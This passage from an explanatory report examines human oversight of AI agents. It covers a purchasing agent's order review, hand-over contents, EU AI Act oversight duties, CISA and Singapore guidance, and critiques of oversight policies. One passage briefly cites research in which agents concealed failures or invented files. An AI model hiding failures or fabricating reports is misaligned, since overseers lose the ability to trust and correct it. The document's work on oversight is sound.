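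Research on older forms of automation supports other remedies. In a 1996 flight simulation by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, people detected more automation failures after they had briefly done the automated task themselves. This result supports rotating reviewers between assisted and unassisted work, though the benefit may not be the same for someone who supervises a purchasing agent all year.

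### Reviewing 400 orders a day

Suppose an AI agent prepares 400 purchase orders a day and eight of them are wrong. A buyer who spends 90 seconds on each order needs ten hours to read them all. If the buyer has only one hour, they could skim every order for nine seconds, or spend 90 seconds on each of 40 orders the software has flagged as suspicious.

Assume that skimming catches 30% of the errors. Assume also that the flagged orders include 60% of the errors, and that the buyer catches 80% of those:

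Skimming: 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 errors caught

Flagged orders: 8 × 0.6 × 0.8 ≈ 3.8 errors caught

Flagging catches more errors for the same hour of work, but more than four a day still get through. The advantage depends on invented assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Caught by skimming | Caught among flagged orders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| Flagged orders include only 30% of the errors | 2.4 | 1.9 |
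| Buyer catches only 54% of the flagged errors | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Skimming catches only 10% after months of routine | 0.8 | 3.8 |

In Yan's experiment, people blocked roughly 54% of excessive actions when an AI model selected the requests. At that rate, flagging has almost no advantage over skimming. Flagging is better only if the share of errors flagged, multiplied by the share of those that the buyer catches, is above 30%.

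These figures give every error equal weight. If one of the eight wrong orders would cost €10,000 and the others €100 each, the company should care mostly about whether the software flags the expensive one. A rule based on order value might flag that order but miss most of the others.

Flagging also leaves 360 orders unread, about three of them wrong. To find out what the software misses, the buyer could read four random unflagged orders a day, which takes six minutes. If the buyer has an 80% chance of recognising an error, this would uncover only one about every seven weeks. Planting incorrect orders would test the software and the buyer sooner, as long as somebody removes them before they reach a supplier.

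If the agent prepares 4,000 orders a day, 80 will be wrong. A reviewer who skims all 4,000 in an hour has less than a second for each. Checking only 40 flagged orders would catch at most half of the errors. At this volume the company has to prevent more errors before review, for example with a fixed rule that blocks any order far above normal use.

The buyer can stop an order only while the supplier still accepts cancellations. Suppose the agent sends the orders at noon and the buyer reviews the flagged ones between three and four. If half of the errors the buyer finds are with suppliers who stopped accepting cancellations before three, the buyer can stop only about 1.9 errors. The buyer would have stopped 2.4 by skimming all the orders before noon. An alert ten minutes before a supplier's cancellation deadline gives the buyer time to read six orders, or fewer if the buyer also has to phone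 the supplier.

A buyer who starts with the earliest deadlines will save more orders than one who works down the list. The company could also hold the 40 flagged orders until the buyer approves them and send the rest at noon. The buyer would then be in the loop for the flagged orders and, as long as suppliers accept cancellations, on the loop for the rest.

### What an agent should hand over

An agent will eventually reach a problem that a person has to solve, and by then the buyer may know little about what it has done. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a small study in which four software engineers became less engaged as a task progressed and overlooked details of what the assistant had produced. A buyer who had lost track in the same way and received only the message "supplier problem, please advise" would have to reconstruct the whole case.

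Suppose the agent orders 250 boxes of gloves from the usual supplier one morning. Later that day, the supplier warns that its factory may close for two weeks, so the agent orders another 250 boxes from a second supplier. It then hands the case to the buyer, who needs five things.

| What to hand over | The glove order |
|---|---|
| Goal | Keep gloves in stock until the factory reopens, at no more than €9 a box |
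| Commitments made | The agent accepted the second supplier's offer of 250 boxes at €8.50 by email |
| Open orders | 400 boxes on their way, 250 from the usual supplier awaiting confirmation, 250 from the second supplier |
| Evidence | Both suppliers' emails and the latest stock count, with its date |
| Deadline | The usual supplier accepts cancellations until four o'clock today |

Commitments need their own entry because some may not appear in the purchasing system. For example, the agent may have agreed to buy from the second supplier for six months without placing an order. A buyer also can't discard an offer that the agent has accepted, whereas a developer can often discard an agent's work and start again.

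The list of open orders should come from the purchasing system, not from the agent's account. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures or invented files, and recommend comparing agents' summaries with the raw record of their actions. For the same reason, the buyer needs to see the supplier's actual email, since the agent could have summarised "the factory may close" as "the factory will close".

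The buyer should see, alongside the deadline, what will happen if they do nothing. Here, the company will probably receive 250 more boxes than it wanted. If the buyer is away, the case should go to a colleague while there is still time to cancel, because a message still unread at four o'clock has the same effect as a decision to keep both orders.

The agent should also stop ordering gloves until the buyer hands the task back. Otherwise the buyer and the agent might both replace a cancelled order, much as the two copilots of flight 447 moved their sidesticks at the same time.

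## Laws and guidance that require human oversight

A company that lets an AI agent buy gloves can usually decide who checks the agent and when. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their risk and will soon require human oversight of those it classes as high-risk. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and the government of Singapore have published voluntary guidance on similar questions.

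### What an overseer must be able to do

The AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it. Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

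- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action, so a system with someone on the loop can comply. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two competent people must each confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The law allows exceptions to this requirement for some police and border work.

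The provider must also enable overseers to remain aware that they may rely too much on the system, a tendency the Act calls automation bias. Even training doesn't reliably prevent this bias, so a warning in the manual might satisfy the Act's wording without changing what overseers do. Bahner and colleagues' experiment suggests that a provider could help more by letting overseers practise on cases with known errors.

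According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must also monitor the system, suspend its use if there is reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Six months of logs are enough to investigate a recent accident, but not to show that overseers have intervened less each year.

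### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The EU postponed these duties shortly before most of them were due to apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made the change and took effect on 27 July 2026. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses of AI listed in Annex III of the Act, which include critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices.

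High-risk systems already in use on the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). A private water company could install an AI safety system in November 2027 and run it unchanged for ten years without having to meet Article 14 or 26. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

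One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. Harmonised standards are written at the Commission's request and published in the EU's Official Journal, and a provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the duties it covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Providers therefore still have no harmonised test of whether a person can oversee a system "effectively".

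### Which industrial systems are high-risk

Annex III covers AI that serves as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on how to apply this category. The law firm McCann FitzGerald points out in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* that the deployer must also be an organisation that its government has designated as a critical entity under a separate EU law. The same pressure monitor could therefore be high-risk at one water company and not at another.

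Under the draft, a safety component directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm. Systems that only improve efficiency or reduce costs don't qualify. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples.

| AI system | High-risk? | Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Yes | Prevents direct damage and injury |
| Measures pressure in a drinking-water network | Yes | Is a safety component in the water supply |
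| Predicts maintenance for a gas pipeline | No | Separate safety systems keep working |
| Forecasts electricity demand | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
| Warns a grid control centre of a likely outage | No | Is one precaution among several, and an operator decides what to do |

In the last example, the Commission reasons that a false warning does not itself cause an outage. It doesn't consider that the system might fail to warn operators of a real problem, which research on automation suggests could catch complacent operators unprepared. The distinction between high-risk and other systems is also hard to apply, because the draft treats a system that detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability as high-risk, but not one that detects anomalies for an operator to check.

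By the Commission's reasoning, Google's cooling system and Yokogawa's distillation controller would probably not be high-risk, because both mainly improve performance while separate controls enforce safety limits. Refineries and chemical plants aren't on the infrastructure list, but AI there could still be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as pressure equipment, that needs an independent safety assessment.

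*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the EU moved machinery to the part of Annex I where sector-specific law takes precedence. According to EUROGIP, a French workplace safety body, the technical duties for high-risk AI will apply to machinery through a further act under the Machinery Regulation. Aircraft and road vehicles also come mainly under their own safety laws, so Article 14 does not directly govern an autopilot.

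### Why ordinary purchasing falls outside

An agent that orders work gloves is very unlikely to be high-risk. Purchasing is not among the uses in Annex III, and a late delivery of gloves does not make the agent a safety component. An agent that orders treatment chemicals for a water company would probably not be high-risk under the draft guidelines either, because it manages stock and doesn't directly protect the water network. That case is harder, though, because running out of chemicals could endanger people.

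The answer could change if the company also let the agent adjust the chemical dose, because the agent might then perform a safety function. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the draft covers agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose, so a company can't necessarily avoid the classification by dividing the work among several agents. Employment is another listed use, so an agent that hired and managed staff in the EU, as Luna did at the shop in San Francisco, would probably be high-risk whatever it bought.

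Adding a person to approve the agent's decisions doesn't remove a system from the high-risk class, because the draft guidelines treat human oversight as a duty that follows from the classification. Legal 500 reported in November 2026 that the Commission had not yet adopted the final guidelines, so the boundaries of the class could still change.

### Guidance for plants and infrastructure

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology is the equipment and software that monitors or controls physical processes, such as valves in a water plant. The guidance is voluntary, but it covers the operator's job in more detail than the AI Act.

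The agencies advise companies to limit AI's active control of infrastructure without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice. When AI changes the control logic, they recommend adding points where a person intervenes, triggered for instance by a safety threshold or a reading from a separate sensor. They also say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

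CISA and its partners warn that operators who rely heavily on AI may lose the ability to run equipment by hand. They recommend training people to check the AI against other evidence, including their own senses. This might have helped at Milford Haven, where the screens gave operators misleading information about a valve. CISA and its partners also suggest that human oversight maintains operators' training. That is doubtful if oversight means clicking "approve", since the accountants who lost their skills were also nominally overseeing their software.

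The guidance is clearest on fallback. Every process that uses AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and companies should set performance thresholds at which this happens. Their emergency plans should cover how to bypass or replace the AI. Contracts with suppliers should let the operator switch AI features off.

The agencies also ask companies to compare false alarms with how often real faults occur. Suppose a pump develops a fault on one day in 1,000. An AI monitor detects 99% of faults but also raises a false alarm on 2% of normal days:

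Real alarms in 1,000 days: 1 × 0.99 ≈ 1

False alarms in 1,000 days: 999 × 0.02 ≈ 20

Only about one alarm in 21 is real, even though the monitor misses almost nothing. An operator who learns to dismiss its alarms is responding to experience, and more training about automation bias won't change the proportion that are false.

### Singapore's framework for AI agents

On 22 January 2026, Singapore's government launched a voluntary framework for companies that use AI agents, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). It is the most relevant of the three to purchasing because, according to Fintech News Singapore, it covers agents that process transactions and make payments.

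The framework has four parts. Companies should limit what an agent can do and reach, make people meaningfully accountable for it, apply technical controls, and train and inform its users. For accountability, companies should define significant checkpoints at which a person must approve an action. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) adds that the framework treats automation bias as a reason to adapt human-in-the-loop arrangements, and recommends regular audits and real-time monitoring alongside the checkpoints.

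For the glove order, a company could place a checkpoint before any payment to a new supplier or any order the supplier won't cancel. An audit could then show whether buyers ever reject anything there. A checkpoint before every order would satisfy the same recommendation, but it would soon produce the approval fatigue seen among programmers.

| | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | CISA and partners | Singapore |
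|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding for high-risk systems from late 2027 | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Approval points | Two people for biometric matches; otherwise the power to override is enough | Where AI actively controls equipment or changes its logic | At significant checkpoints the company defines |
| Operator skill | Overseers need competence and training | Keep manual skills and learn to check AI output | Train users |
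| Manual fallback | A safe halt, but no duty to run the process by hand | Return to conventional or manual control | Not among the four headings |

### Being assigned and being able to intervene

None of the three sets a time within which a person must be able to notice a problem and correct it. Suppose a valve sticks and a vessel will overflow in 12 minutes. The alarm sounds after three minutes. The operator takes four to notice it among other alarms, six to find the cause and two to close another valve:

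Time needed: 3 + 4 + 6 + 2 = 15 minutes

Even with the right training, full authority and a working stop control, this operator would act three minutes too late to stop the vessel from overflowing. A company would discover this only by timing operators in a realistic exercise with other alarms sounding.

Article 14 is the best legal basis for requiring such an exercise, because it requires that people can oversee the system effectively. Under the Act, providers must also assess the necessary oversight measures in their technical documentation, but they don't have to measure how real overseers perform. A regulator might accept a well-argued description of the screen and the stop button. It won't be clear how strictly regulators interpret "effectively" until the duties apply.

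Article 26 comes closer to requiring only that someone be assigned. It does require overseers to be competent, but as Gan and Gan point out, the Act doesn't specify how they stay competent while AI does the routine work, or how anyone verifies it. According to an article published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, companies tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. By contrast, the nuclear rules make reactor operators pass an annual test, and the driving regulation gives drivers at least ten seconds to take over in most cases. Those rules only partly establish that a person can cope, but an inspector can check whether a company has followed them.

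Companies that followed CISA's advice would produce more useful evidence, because they would have to define when the AI hands over control and what happens next. But the advice doesn't specify how often operators should practise or how fast they must respond, so a plant could write an excellent fallback procedure that none of its current staff has ever carried out.

### Whether the law should rely on human oversight

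Ben Green made the best-known legal criticism of these policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies do harm by making it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms and by letting agencies and suppliers shift blame to the person who was supposed to catch the mistakes. Green proposed that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have a say before the agency could go ahead.

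Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question why the Act names automation bias but no other cognitive bias, which its legislative history doesn't explain. They also argue that the Act gives the duty to make overseers aware of the bias to the wrong party, or at least to only one of the right ones. The duty falls on the provider, but many causes of the bias, such as workload and time pressure, are under the deployer's control. For example, a provider can design a clear screen for a purchasing system and still have no influence over a manager who gives one buyer 400 orders an hour. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the harmonised standards refer to current research on automation bias and hold both providers and deployers to account.

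Defenders of the Act can answer part of Green's criticism. Article 14 treats oversight as a safeguard against the risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data, so a provider cannot use a human overseer to justify a faulty system. Under the draft guidelines, a company also cannot avoid the high-risk rules by adding a person. Even so, the overseer may still miss the remaining errors.

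In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price agree that adding a person often fails to fix a poor algorithm, but point out that people can serve other purposes, such as giving those affected someone to hold responsible. They want lawmakers to state which role the person has and then regulate the person and the machine as one system. For example, a buyer whose role is to catch wrong quantities needs time and independent information, while one whose role is to answer to suppliers needs the authority to correct mistakes.

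Green wrote about government decisions, such as those on benefits or bail, where nobody may ever learn what the right decision was. In a plant or a purchasing department, a company can often introduce a known error on purpose and see whether anyone stops it in time. His demand for evidence that oversight works is therefore easier to meet in industry, and regulators could reasonably require that evidence before companies rely on human oversight.
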